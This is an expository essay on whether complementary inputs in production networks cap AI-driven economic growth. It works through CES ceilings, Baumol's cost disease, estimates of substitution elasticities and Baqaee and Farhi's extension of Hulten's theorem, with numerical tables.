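# Complementary inputs in production networks and the bottleneck argument against explosive AI growth

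## The bottleneck argument and the terms it uses

The bottleneck argument, from growth economics, is that AI cannot make the economy grow explosively if it improves some inputs very quickly while other necessary inputs improve slowly. Producing almost anything takes several inputs, and a large supply of one rarely makes up for a shortage of another, so the slow inputs (the bottlenecks) limit total output. Much of the support for this comes from research on how industries buy from one another, which isn't specifically about AI.

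Memory chips are a current example of inputs that cannot replace each other. Every smartphone needs both working memory (DRAM) and storage (NAND), and in 2026 AI data centres bought so much of both that phone makers ran short. According to Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026), the market-research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects phone shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027, to 953 million, while the average price rises 28.7% and then 16.5%, to 682 dollars. Part of that price rise comes from a drop in the number of phones under 200 dollars, which IDC expects to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) notes that losing cheap models can raise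 the average even if no individual price changes.

A phone maker can't make up for scarce memory with a better screen. It can use somewhat less memory, and iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026* gives the example of a phone that had 12GB of working memory a year earlier and might now have 8GB. But Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, report that memory costs rose by over 300% in a year, and a third less memory at four times the price still costs about 2.7 times as much. Spending moves towards the scarce input, and fewer phones get made. The bottleneck argument concerns the reverse case, in which some inputs become abundant and the rest do not. The mechanism is the same, because a glut of screens would not produce more phones either. Bottlenecks can also ease with time, and Gangwar notes that IDC expects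 some relief in the second half of 2028.

### Production networks and substitution

A memory chip in a phone is an *intermediate input*, a good or service that a firm buys from another firm and uses up in production. These purchases among industries form the *production network*, which statisticians record in input-output tables.

An industry's *sales share*, also called its Domar weight, is its total sales divided by GDP. Suppose an economy has only two industries: chip makers, who sell $20 billion of memory to phone makers, and phone makers, who sell $100 billion of phones to the public. GDP is $100 billion, because it counts only final goods. The phone industry's sales share is 1 and the chip industry's is 0.2, so sales shares can add up to more than 1. *Total factor productivity* (TFP) is the output a producer gets from given quantities of inputs. It rises when a factory makes more chips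 with the same workers, machines and materials.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how readily buyers swap one input for another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. If memory becomes 10% more expensive relative to other parts and phone makers respond by using about 5% less of it relative to those parts, the elasticity is about 0.5. An elasticity of zero means buyers use the inputs in fixed proportions, whatever their relative price. Inputs with an elasticity below one are *complements*. When one becomes more expensive, buyers cut back on it by a smaller percentage than its price rose, so its share of their spending goes up.

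### How high is the ceiling?

Economists usually work with a production function in which this elasticity stays constant, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). For two inputs, X and Z, it is

$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left[s\left(\frac{X}{X_0}\right)^{\frac{e-1}{e}}+(1-s)\left(\frac{Z}{Z_0}\right)^{\frac{e-1}{e}}\right]^{\frac{e}{e-1}}$$

where Y is output, a subscript 0 marks a starting value, s is the share of spending that goes to X at the start, and e is the elasticity. (Many papers write ρ for the exponent (e−1)/e; Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the growth models, do so.)

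As e approaches zero, the formula becomes fixed proportions: Y/Y₀ equals the smaller of X/X₀ and Z/Z₀, and extra units of the more plentiful input add nothing to output. As e approaches one, it becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, in which Y/Y₀ equals (X/X₀) to the power s times (Z/Z₀) to the power 1−s. Spending shares then never change, because the fall in an input's price exactly offsets any rise in its quantity. When e is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough Z can make up for a shortage of X.

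Now let AI make Z unlimited while X stays fixed. When e is below one, the exponent (e−1)/e is negative, so the Z term shrinks towards zero as Z grows. Only s remains inside the brackets, and output can rise at most by the factor

$$s^{\frac{e}{e-1}}$$

With equal shares (s = 0.5), the ceiling is 1.08 times the starting level for e = 0.1, 2 times for e = 0.5 and 512 times for e = 0.9. At e = 1 there is no ceiling. The table shows how output approaches these ceilings.

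| Increase in Z | Output, e = 0.1 | Output, e = 0.5 | Output, e = 0.9 | Output, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 1.08 | 1.82 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| 1,000 times | 1.08 | 2.00 | 16.6 | 31.6 |
| Unlimited | 1.08 | 2 | 512 | no ceiling |

This example is an illustration, not an estimate. Real economies have more than two inputs, and holding X fixed rules out the obvious response, which is for people to move from making Z to making X. Still, the example shows how much the size of the increase in Z matters, which verbal versions of the argument tend to hide. If Z doubles, an elasticity of 0.9 gives practically the same output as an elasticity of one. The results differ much only when the increase in Z is enormous, and even then output can grow a great deal before it nears the ceiling.

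The argument also depends on what counts as explosive growth, which can mean growth many times faster than the historical rate of the richest economies, or growth whose rate keeps rising. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, according to Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). At ten times that rate, an economy would reach the 1.08 ceiling in about five months, the ceiling of 2 in under four years, and the ceiling of 512 in 34 years. A ceiling of 512 rules out growth that accelerates forever, but it still allows a generation of growth that is explosive in the first sense. Showing that e is below one is therefore not enough, because the argument depends on how large e is.

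Published illustrations are just as sensitive to e. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calculates that infinite software would make the United States just 2% richer today, since software is about 2% of GDP. The ceiling formula gives the same result with s = 0.98 and e = 0.5, but it gives 20% with e = 0.9. In another of his calculations, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that figure with s = 0.5 and e = 0.2, but if e were 0.5, as in the software example, GDP would double.

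People often make this point by describing production as a chain of "weak links". *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a model on this idea. In its extreme case, every task but one has infinite output, and total output equals the output of the remaining task. This limit is a tight constraint when the elasticity is low, but a much looser one when the elasticity is close to 1. With two tasks of equal output and e = 0.9, total output in the paper's formula starts at 1/512 of either task's output, so it can rise 512-fold before reaching the limit, which is the same ceiling as in the table.

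### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the underlying pattern in the 1960s. When an industry's productivity grows quickly, its prices fall, and if people don't buy proportionately more of its output, its share of spending falls too. Slow industries then take up a growing share. This is *Baumol's cost disease*, and it lowers average productivity growth even if no industry slows down. Suppose half of spending goes to manufacturing, where productivity grows 4% a year, and half to services, where it doesn't grow. Average growth is 2%, but it falls to 1% once services take three-quarters of spending. Baumol and his co-author William Bowen used a Schubert string quartet as their example of a service that technology barely speeds up.

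The CES example shows the same drift. With e = 0.5, a tenfold increase in Z raises the fixed input's share of spending from 50% to 91%, so further improvements in Z act on only 9% of the economy. Trammell and Korinek give the limiting case, sometimes called the Baumol condition. When inputs are strongly complementary, output growth converges to the growth rate of the slowest-growing input, and that input's share converges to one. In the CES formula this happens at any elasticity below one, though it takes a very long time when the elasticity is close to one.

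Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang applied the idea to AI in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They imagine an economy that writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, and suggest that a hundredfold gain in writing speed might only double the economy's size. The CES formula gives the same result for equal shares and an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 0.9, the economy would grow to about seven and a half times its original size. Ramani and Wang say in a note that the exact numbers depend on how demand responds to prices and incomes.

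*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) is the fullest early treatment of the argument. In its model, GDP is a CES combination of many tasks, with an elasticity of substitution below one. People perform each task until firms automate it, and then machines perform it. Automation raises the share of income that goes to the machines' owners. But as machines accumulate, the goods they make become cheap, and spending on those goods falls. In one simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The automated fraction approaches 100% and GDP grows steadily, but workers still receive around two-thirds of income because production depends on the few tasks that only they can do.

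Aghion and colleagues then consider two kinds of explosive growth. In the first, the growth rate rises without limit, which can happen if goods production is fully automated and technical progress continues. In the second, output becomes infinite in a finite time, which can happen if research is fully automated and new ideas don't become too much harder to find. If firms automate only some of the tasks and the elasticity is below one, scarce labour limits growth and neither happens. With an elasticity of exactly one, though, automating a large enough fraction of tasks is sufficient for an explosion. Their result against explosive growth therefore depends on both complementary tasks and incomplete automation.

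The argument can also be made by supposing that superintelligence arrives and raises productivity to infinity, but only in some share of tasks. The remaining tasks then determine output, as the fixed input does in the two-input example. Aghion and colleagues point to computing, which has become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, and to power plants, which have improved modestly and face physical limits on the efficiency of heat engines. Economic growth did not speed up over that period. They conclude that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may constrain growth, while what we do well may matter little.

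The history of computing is suggestive, but computers took over a limited set of tasks, and the dispute is about a technology that might take over most of them. Aghion and colleagues themselves model a case in which superintelligence also speeds up innovation in physical tasks, and output then explodes along with intelligence. Whether an input is a bottleneck depends on how fast it improves once AI is working on it, which an elasticity does not measure.

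### The argument in three steps

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Industries cannot easily swap one input for another. Enghin Atalay's 2017 estimate for purchases between US industries is the main evidence here.
2. Uneven productivity gains therefore add less to total output than sales shares suggest. The benchmark is Hulten's theorem, which multiplies a small productivity gain by the industry's sales share, and David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out in 2019 what the benchmark leaves out when shocks are large.
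3. So AI that improves only some inputs cannot cause explosive growth, whatever the more dramatic forecasts predict.

In the first step of the argument, an "input" is something that one industry buys from another, such as steel or memory chips, but in the models of AI it is usually a task that a person or a machine performs. An elasticity measured for one kind of input may not hold for the other, and the table shows how much the result can change between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 0.9. The next three sections test these steps in turn.

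## Measuring how easily industries can swap inputs

Economists can't observe an elasticity of substitution directly, so they infer it from how firms' spending changes when prices change. Suppose the price of lumber rises by 10% relative to the whole bundle of inputs that a furniture maker buys from other firms. If the furniture maker goes on using lumber in the same proportion, lumber's share of its spending on inputs also rises by 10%. The more it cuts back on lumber, the less the share rises. For small changes, the CES formula from the previous section implies

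$$\Delta\log(\text{share of spending})=(1-e)\times\Delta\log(\text{relative price})$$

where e is the elasticity. On a graph of share changes against price changes, the slope is therefore 1 − e. It is positive for complements and negative for substitutes.

Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, applied this to the US input-output accounts for 1997 to 2013. He grouped the economy into 30 industries and compared yearly changes in what each industry spent on its ten largest suppliers with yearly changes in those suppliers' prices. To illustrate the method, he plotted four buying industries (lumber, furniture, non-metallic minerals, and electric and gas utilities), each against its most important supplier. The average slope is 0.85, which gives an elasticity of 0.15. At that elasticity, a 10% rise in the relative price of lumber leads furniture makers to use about 1.5% less of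 it, and its share of their spending rises by about 8.5%. The relationship is statistically significant in all four industries except minerals.

Most of the price changes in these plots are small. Lumber's price relative to furniture makers' other inputs moves by roughly 6% at most in a year. The bottleneck argument applies the elasticity to inputs that AI might make 90% or 99% cheaper. The elasticity stays the same over such a range in a CES function, but this is an assumption, and the data don't show that it's true.

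### Military spending as an instrument

The slope measures substitution only if prices change for reasons unrelated to the buyer's own methods. Suppose furniture makers switch to designs that need more wood. Their extra demand raises the price of lumber, and the new designs raise lumber's share of their spending. Price and share would rise together even if furniture makers could easily have used something else, so the estimated elasticity would be too low. Atalay was particularly concerned about productivity, because a change in an industry's productivity can alter both relative prices and what the industry spends on each input.

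The usual remedy is an *instrument*, a variable that moves prices but has no other connection with the choice under study. Atalay used US military spending, following earlier work by Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr. He first calculated how much of each industry's 1997 output went to the military, directly or through its customers. Makers of ships, aircraft and tanks sell the largest share directly, while petroleum refiners depend on military orders more indirectly. He then multiplied each industry's exposure by the yearly change in military spending to predict the change in demand for its output. He did this for the supplier, the buyer, and the buyer's suppliers as a group. Finally, he measured how spending shares responded to the part of each price change that these predictions could explain.

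If the Pentagon orders more aircraft, for example, metal becomes more expensive for appliance makers too, even though the way they make appliances hasn't changed. Their response shows how easily they can replace metal with other inputs. The method works as long as military orders affect an industry's mix of inputs only through prices. Atalay also tried growth in Chinese exports as an instrument, but left it out because it was associated with higher prices instead of the lower ones it should have produced.

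Atalay's instrumented estimates of the elasticity are −0.13 without controls for shocks common to all industries in a given year and −0.11 with them, and the standard errors are about 0.2. A negative elasticity would mean that firms use relatively more of an input when it gets more expensive, which makes no sense in the model, but the estimates are too imprecise to exclude zero or a small positive number. The upper end of the 90% confidence interval is near 0.2. Atalay chose 0.1 as the benchmark for the rest of his work because it is in the middle of the positive part of that interval. This is a reasonable choice, but the data would fit 0.02 or 0.18 about as well.

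Without the instrument, the estimates are −0.07 and −0.13, so the correction hardly changes them. The instrumented estimates are also close to zero when the economy is split into 67 industries, and about 0.2 when it is split into nine. Atalay found somewhat easier substitution abroad. His uninstrumented estimates, all below one, are between 0.2 and 0.4 for Denmark, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Spain, and 0.7 for France.

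The same regressions give a second elasticity, which is easy to confuse with the first. It measures how readily an industry swaps its purchased inputs as a whole for its own labour and capital, for instance by making a part in-house instead of buying it. The instrumented estimates are 0.84 and 0.88, with standard errors of 0.44 and 0.35, so Atalay could not reject a value of one, which he used in his benchmark. A separate exercise with factory-level data gave 0.4 to 0.8. This imprecision matters a great deal for the bottleneck argument. The ceiling from the previous section, for two inputs that start with equal shares of spending, is 38 times the starting output at an elasticity of 0.84 and 161 times at 0.88, compared with 1.08 times at 0.1.

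### What Atalay used the estimate for

Atalay wanted to explain business cycles, in which industries tend to boom and slump together. One possible cause is something that hits all industries at once, such as a rise in interest rates. Another is trouble that spreads from one industry to others. For example, a strike at a car-parts maker also hurts the car factories that need the parts and the steel mills that supply them. If firms can't easily replace a missing input, troubles that begin in single industries can make many industries move together.

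To see how much of the pattern this explains, he built a model of the 30 industries and used their actual output growth from 1960 to 2013 to infer each industry's productivity shocks. He then separated the part common to all industries from the rest. Industry-specific shocks account for 83% of the variation in total output growth in his benchmark, but only 21% when he sets all the elasticities to one, as most earlier work had done. Common shocks explain almost all of the 2008–09 recession when the elasticity between purchased inputs is one, but only 1.4 percentage points of the 15.7-point fall relative to trend when it is 0.1.

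The 83% also depends on how easily consumers switch between the products of different industries, which Atalay did not estimate. He assumed a value of one, close to an earlier estimate of 0.9. At 1.8, which he considers improbably high, the industry-specific part falls to 43%.

Atalay argues that, to a first order, complementary inputs don't make a shock to one industry more damaging to the economy. Suppose productivity falls in the steel industry. When steel is hard to replace, car makers and builders lose more output, but they also keep buying steel, so the steel industry itself shrinks less. In a simplified version of his model, the two effects cancel exactly, and the effect on total output depends only on the steel industry's sales share, as Hulten's theorem implies. The elasticity matters to Atalay because it changes what economists should infer when they see industries moving together.

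His results show that US industries have trouble replacing inputs within a year, which supports the first step of the bottleneck argument. They don't settle the second step, that this difficulty reduces the gains from a very large improvement in one industry. Whether it does depends on effects beyond the first order, which Baqaee and Farhi worked out using elasticities like his.

### Differences between industries

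Atalay's estimate is also an average over very different buyers. Gosselin (2026), in *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks*, estimates a separate elasticity for each of 66 US industries, using data up to 2024. He compares the different inputs that one industry buys in one year, rather than using an instrument. Anything that affects all of an industry's purchases in that year, such as a change in its productivity, drops out of the comparison. He also separates switching between kinds of input from switching between domestic and imported versions of the same input.

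When Gosselin estimates a single elasticity for all industries, he gets 0.29, with a standard error of 0.02. His separate estimates for each industry range from zero to 2.8. Eight industries are at zero, including rail transport, paper, food manufacturing and petroleum refining. Computer manufacturing is at 0.37, car manufacturing at 0.53 and computer systems design at 0.85. Four industries are above one, but Gosselin doubts that the accounts for three of them (housing, insurance and social assistance) describe a production process at all. Housing, for instance, consists mostly of the rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves.

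The elasticity is higher than the common estimate in 42 of the 66 industries, and the median is about 0.42. Gosselin attributes the gap to oil and gas. Those industries have the most variable spending shares, so they dominate the common estimate, and they are also among the least able to substitute inputs. A single elasticity therefore makes the typical industry look more rigid than it is. It also raises the losses in his simulations of industry-level shocks, where GDP falls by an average of 1.98% with the common elasticity and 1.63% with separate ones.

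Gosselin also tried Atalay's instrument on the newer data. It gave an elasticity of −0.40 with a standard error of 0.91, and military spending explained only about 0.2% of the variation in prices. This estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with almost any view of substitution, which is a good reason to give more weight to the 0.29 estimate. But Gosselin's method removes shocks to all of a buyer's inputs, not changes that affect just one of them. A change like the switch to wood-heavy furniture would still push the estimate down.

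The estimates for individual industries are less reliable than the overall pattern. Poirier and Vermandel used a different method on 32 industries and also found complements in nearly all of them, with a common elasticity of 0.22. But their estimate for petroleum refining is 1.08, the highest of all their industries, while Gosselin's is zero. Both sets of estimates favour complements in the short run, but neither is reliable enough to identify which industry will be the bottleneck.

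All of these numbers refer to broad industries. They measure whether a car maker can use plastic instead of steel, and are little help in judging whether it can buy steel from a different mill. Atalay points out that studies of consumers find much larger elasticities between varieties of the same product, such as two red wines or ready-mix concrete from two plants. Buyers can therefore often get around a shortage at one supplier even when they can't easily get around a shortage of the whole product.

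### Time to adjust

A firm that has a year to respond to a price change mostly has to work with the machines and designs it already owns. With more time, it can redesign the product or build a different factory. Consistent with this, Atalay's estimates of the elasticity rise from −0.07 and −0.13 to 0.29 when he measures changes over two years instead of one. His instruments were too weak to use over the longer period, so this comparison uses uninstrumented estimates for both.

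Sudden disruptions show how little firms can swap inputs at first. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2019) estimated elasticities for individual firms using the 2011 earthquake in Japan, which cut off supplies to multinational firms in the United States. They found elasticities close to zero within the first year, which indicates strong complementarity. Their main comparison is between inputs from Japan and inputs from elsewhere, which might be expected to be easier to swap than different materials such as steel and plastic.

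When a shortage is severe, small differences in a low elasticity have large consequences. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, economists disagreed about what a stop to Russian energy imports would cost Germany. According to Gosselin, their forecasts rested almost entirely on how easily German producers could replace that energy, and small changes in the assumed elasticity greatly increased the projected loss of GDP. The CES formula shows why. Take an input that accounts for 1% of spending and cut its supply by 30%. (These are round numbers for illustration, not German data.)

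| Elasticity | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

Atalay's estimates are consistent with any elasticity from zero to 0.2, so on his evidence alone the loss could be anywhere from under 1% to 30%. This uncertainty matters much less when an input becomes abundant. With equal starting shares and any elasticity in that range, output can't exceed 1.19 times its starting level however abundant the input becomes, which is far from explosive growth. For AI, the important uncertainty is whether the elasticity stays this low once firms have had years to adapt.

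Research on trade suggests that adaptation is slow but substantial. In *The long and short run of trade elasticities*, Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023) found that the elasticity of imports with respect to tariffs is −0.76 in the first year and about −2 in the long run, which takes seven to ten years to reach. These figures include switching between countries of origin as well as between products, so they can't be used as estimates of the elasticity of substitution between industries' inputs.

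*The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2022) measured long-run substitution between inputs directly, using data from Indian factories. In 1991 a balance-of-payments crisis pushed India into sudden reforms, and average import tariffs fell from about 80% to 30% by 1997. Tariffs on some goods fell much further than on others, and domestic prices fell by about 1.3% for every ten-percentage-point cut. Because the cuts came quickly and left industries little chance to lobby, Peter and Ruane could use them as an instrument for prices. They compared 5,150 factories' spending on eight kinds of material, such as metals, textiles and chemicals, in 1989 and 1996.

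Their estimate is 3.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 to 4.4, so these materials were substitutes over seven years. If two materials each start with half of a factory's spending and one becomes 10% more expensive relative to the other, its share eventually falls to 45%. At Atalay's benchmark elasticity, it would rise to 52%. Lower tariffs also gave factories access to better imported materials, which could have made them look more flexible than they were. But factories that never used imported materials gave almost the same result, and the estimate stayed well above one in simulations where Indian suppliers improved their quality. *Intermediate Input Substitutability* (Peter and Ruane, 2026), the later version of the study, reports much lower elasticities over shorter periods and for temporary price changes, so differences between India and the US probably don't fully explain the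 gap between these results and the US ones.

The Indian factories were much less able to substitute between broader groups of inputs. Peter and Ruane estimate an elasticity of 0.4 between energy, materials and services, and 0.6 between purchased inputs as a whole and the factory's own labour and capital. The table below compares the main estimates, and its last column gives the ceiling on output for two inputs with equal starting shares.

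| Source | Inputs compared | Time to adjust | Elasticity | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atalay, benchmark | Products of 30 US industries | 1 year | 0.1 | 1.08 |
| Atalay, no instrument | Products of 30 US industries | 2 years | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Gosselin, common estimate | Products of 66 US industries | 1 year | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| Gosselin, median industry | Products of 66 US industries | 1 year | 0.42 | 1.65 |
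| Peter and Ruane | Energy, materials and services | 7 years | 0.4 | 1.59 |
| Peter and Ruane | Purchased inputs against labour and capital | 7 years | 0.6 | 2.83 |
| Peter and Ruane | Eight kinds of material | 7 years | 3.1 | None |

Forecasts of explosive growth usually cover a decade or more, and the price changes they describe would be permanent, so the seven-year estimates fit the question better than Atalay's. If AI made one material very cheap, factories could redesign their products around it, and the scarcity of other materials would not hold them back for long. But if AI made services very cheap while energy stayed scarce, an elasticity of 0.4 would still imply a low ceiling on output after seven years. The 0.4 estimate comes from Indian manufacturing in the 1990s, and it is uncertain how well it applies to an economy reorganising around AI.

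## Working out what a shock to one industry does to total output

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for how much one industry matters to the whole economy. According to *Hulten's theorem*, in an efficient economy a small change in an industry's productivity changes total output by that change times the industry's sales share:

$$\Delta\log Y=\lambda\times\Delta\log A$$

where Y is total output, A is the industry's productivity and λ is its sales share. In the phone economy from the first section, chip makers have a sales share of 0.2, so GDP rises by 0.2% if they get 1% more chips from the same inputs. If both industries improve by 1%, GDP rises by 1.2%, because phone makers gain from cheaper chips as well as from their own improvement. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example with a larger shock. A technology that accounts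 for a fifth of spending becomes 10% less productive, and total output ends up a fiftieth lower.

As in Atalay's steel example, the elasticity makes no difference to the effect of a small shock. The reason is that an efficient economy already uses its workers and materials where they are worth most. When chip makers improve by 1%, the direct gain is 1% more chips, worth 1% of chip sales. Firms then move some workers and change what they buy, but the old arrangement was already the best one, so small moves away from it change total output by practically nothing. (This is an application of the envelope theorem.)

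An economy is efficient here if no rearrangement of resources within its physical limits would raise output. An economy whose workers can't change industry may still be efficient, but some real economies are not. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) shows that if firms carry costly debt and lack full information about shocks, an industry's sales share generally gives the wrong estimate of how a shock to that industry affects total output, even when the shock is small.

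### Sales shares move

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, showed that Hulten's theorem can be a very poor approximation for large shocks, though it remains exactly true for small shocks in efficient economies.

The theorem uses the industry's sales share from before the shock, but the shock changes that share. A large improvement is like a series of small ones, each of which adds to output in proportion to the industry's sales share at that point. If the share falls, later improvements add less than earlier ones.

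Baqaee and Farhi calculate how fast the share moves in a simple economy, where every industry sells directly to consumers and workers can't change industry. For each unit increase in log A, the share initially changes by

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)$$

where e is the elasticity of substitution between the industries' products. If e is exactly one, the share doesn't move and Hulten's rule is right for shocks of any size. If e is below one, the expression is negative, so an industry that improves loses share and an industry that deteriorates gains it.

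Adding this effect to Hulten's rule gives the second-order approximation:

$$\log\frac{Y}{Y_0}\approx\lambda\log A+\frac{1}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right)(\log A)^2$$

where A is now productivity relative to its starting level. The last term contains a square, so it has the same sign whether productivity rises or falls. With complements it is always negative. Complementarity therefore makes losses larger and gains smaller than Hulten's rule predicts, and the bottleneck argument relies on the second of these effects.

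The signs reverse with substitutes. Baqaee and Farhi note that a large improvement at one firm, whose rivals mostly sell substitutes, can therefore add more to output than the firm's sales share implies, while the same improvement across its whole industry adds less.

If two industries have equal sales and an elasticity of 0.5, and productivity doubles in one of them, log A is 0.69, so Hulten's term is 0.35 and the correction is −0.06. Output rises to 1.33 times its old level, compared with 1.41 times under Hulten's rule alone. If productivity halves instead, output falls to 0.67 of its old level, compared with 0.71 under Hulten's rule. Halving productivity therefore lowers output by a larger factor (1.5) than doubling it raises output (1.33).

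### When workers can change industry

Reallocation makes the correction smaller. The improved industry can now make enough with fewer people, so if workers can move freely, some go to industries where output is scarce. Baqaee and Farhi show that the last factor in the formula then changes from 1 − 1/e to e − 1. This halves the correction at an elasticity of 0.5 and cuts it by nine-tenths at Atalay's benchmark of 0.1.

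The table gives total output, relative to its starting level, for the two equal industries with an elasticity of 0.5.

| Productivity in one industry | Hulten's rule | Second-order formula, no reallocation | Exact, no reallocation | Exact, full reallocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Half | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 2 times | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
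| 10 times | 3.16 | 1.63 | 1.82 | 2.31 |
| 100 times | 10 | 0.71 | 1.98 | 3.31 |
| Unlimited | no ceiling | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Reallocating workers hardly matters when one industry's productivity doubles, but it raises the ceiling on total output from 2 to 4 times its original level. As that industry's productivity grows without limit, almost everyone ends up working in the other industry, which doubles the other industry's output and therefore the ceiling. This happens at any elasticity below one. At 0.1, the ceiling rises from 1.08 to 2.16, so even an unlimited improvement in half the economy only slightly more than doubles total output.

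Baqaee and Farhi think the version without reallocation is more realistic for the short run and the version with full reallocation is better for the medium to long run. Forecasts of AI-driven growth over a decade or more are closer to the full-reallocation version, which gives larger gains.

### What the production network adds

Walmart and electricity production each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's rule a shock of the same size to either has the same effect on total output. Losing much of the country's electricity seems obviously worse than losing much of Walmart, and Baqaee and Farhi explain why.

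Consumers can respond to trouble at Walmart by buying other things. But if every industry depends equally on electricity, they can't avoid an electricity shortage this way, because whatever they buy instead needs electricity too. Consumers' willingness to switch products then drops out of the formula, and the effect on output depends on producers' ability to replace electricity, which is much more limited. The next table applies the exact formula without reallocation to an industry with a 4% sales share, using round illustrative elasticities of 0.9 for consumers switching between products and 0.1 for producers replacing an input.

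| Change in total output | Productivity halves | Productivity doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Hulten's rule | −2.7% | +2.8% |
| Elasticity of 0.9 | −2.8% | +2.7% |
| Elasticity of 0.1 | −29% | +0.5% |

The industry is the same size in every row. At an elasticity of 0.1, halving its productivity cuts total output by 29%, while doubling it adds almost nothing. The 29% loss also depends on workers staying where they are. If they could move freely into electricity production, the loss would be 3.7%.

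In real networks, some industries use far more electricity than others, so consumers can partly avoid it by buying from the ones that use less. Baqaee and Farhi's general formula, in its version with freely mobile labour, adds up the responses of all buyers, including households. A buyer counts for more if it is large, if its elasticity is far from one, and if some of its inputs depend much more than others on the shocked industry. If all its inputs depend equally on that industry, the buyer gains nothing by switching between them.

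Purchases between industries also affect the sum of all sales shares, which is 1.2 in the phone economy. This sum measures how much a general improvement builds up as goods pass from one producer to the next. If labour and purchased inputs are complements, the sum falls after an improvement and rises after a deterioration, which again makes gains smaller and losses larger.

### Very large shocks

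The second-order formula can also fail for large shocks, as the table for two equal industries shows. When productivity in one industry rises a hundredfold and workers can't move, output rises to 1.98 times its old level. Hulten's rule gives 10 times. The second-order formula gives 0.71 times, which would absurdly mean that the improvement makes the economy 29% poorer.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the sales share keeps falling at its initial rate. The improving industry's share then reaches zero once its productivity is 7.4 times the starting level. Beyond that point the share is negative, so every further improvement counts as a loss. In the exact solution the share only approaches zero, and it is still about 1% after a hundredfold improvement. The formula is therefore no use if AI makes some inputs a hundred times cheaper, and economists have to solve the full model instead.

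Approximations around the starting point, including Baqaee and Farhi's, have infinitely large errors for the most extreme shocks, as Dew-Becker (2023) points out in *Tail Risk in Production Networks*. He instead works out what happens in a similar model as a shock grows without limit. Eventually each further percentage change in productivity has a constant percentage effect on output, and that effect depends on whether each elasticity is above or below one, but not on how far. In the example with two equal industries, each further halving of productivity eventually almost halves output, and each further doubling adds almost nothing. The same is true at an elasticity of 0.9, though output levels off at a far higher point.

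Dew-Becker also estimated how much a very large negative shock to each industry would reduce US GDP. The correlation between these estimates and sales shares is only about 60%. Electricity, trucking, oil and legal services have the largest estimated effects. Restaurants are about the same size as electricity, but shutting them during the Covid pandemic was not catastrophic for GDP.

### Three estimates from data

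Baqaee and Farhi first estimated how much this matters for business cycles. They built a model from data on 88 US sectors, excluding government, and simulated random productivity shocks of realistic size. Bad shocks reduce output more than good ones raise it, so fluctuations lower average output. In the version without reallocation, this loss is 0.23% of output with yearly shocks and 1.30% with the larger shocks that build up over four years. The usual measure of losses from business cycles, which is based only on people's dislike of risk, is about 0.01% and 0.05% respectively in the same model.

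This estimate depends on a low elasticity between purchased inputs, like the one Atalay finds. Baqaee and Farhi set it at 0.001, which they describe as matching his estimates, although his own benchmark is 0.1. When they raise it to 0.2, and the elasticity between labour and purchased inputs from 0.5 to 0.6, the losses fall to 0.13% and 0.72%. A value of 0.1 would probably give something in between. Allowing full reallocation also reduces the losses, to about 0.1% and 0.5%. Baqaee and Farhi prefer their main version because it reproduces how much sales shares actually fluctuate. This match supports their choice less than it seems to, because the comparison assumes that productivity shocks cause all of the fluctuation.

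Baqaee and Farhi's estimate for the oil shocks of the 1970s uses no elasticity. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to a peak of $37 in 1980, and by 1980 production had fallen 13% behind its trend. Oil's share of world GDP was 1.8% in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23% of world output. But by 1979 the share had risen to 7.6%. Baqaee and Farhi show that averaging the shares from before and after a shock captures the second-order effect, and the average of 4.7% gives a loss of 0.61%. Nobody knows the exact size of the oil shock, but this estimate is 2.6 times Hulten's for any assumed size.

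The oil episode also provides a rough check on Atalay's estimate. In the simple economy without reallocation, a 13% shortfall raises oil's share from 1.8% to 7.6% if the elasticity is about 0.08, which is close to his benchmark. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because oil's share may have risen for other reasons and this elasticity is between oil and everything else. The averaging method also cannot forecast the effects of AI, because it requires sales shares from after the shock.

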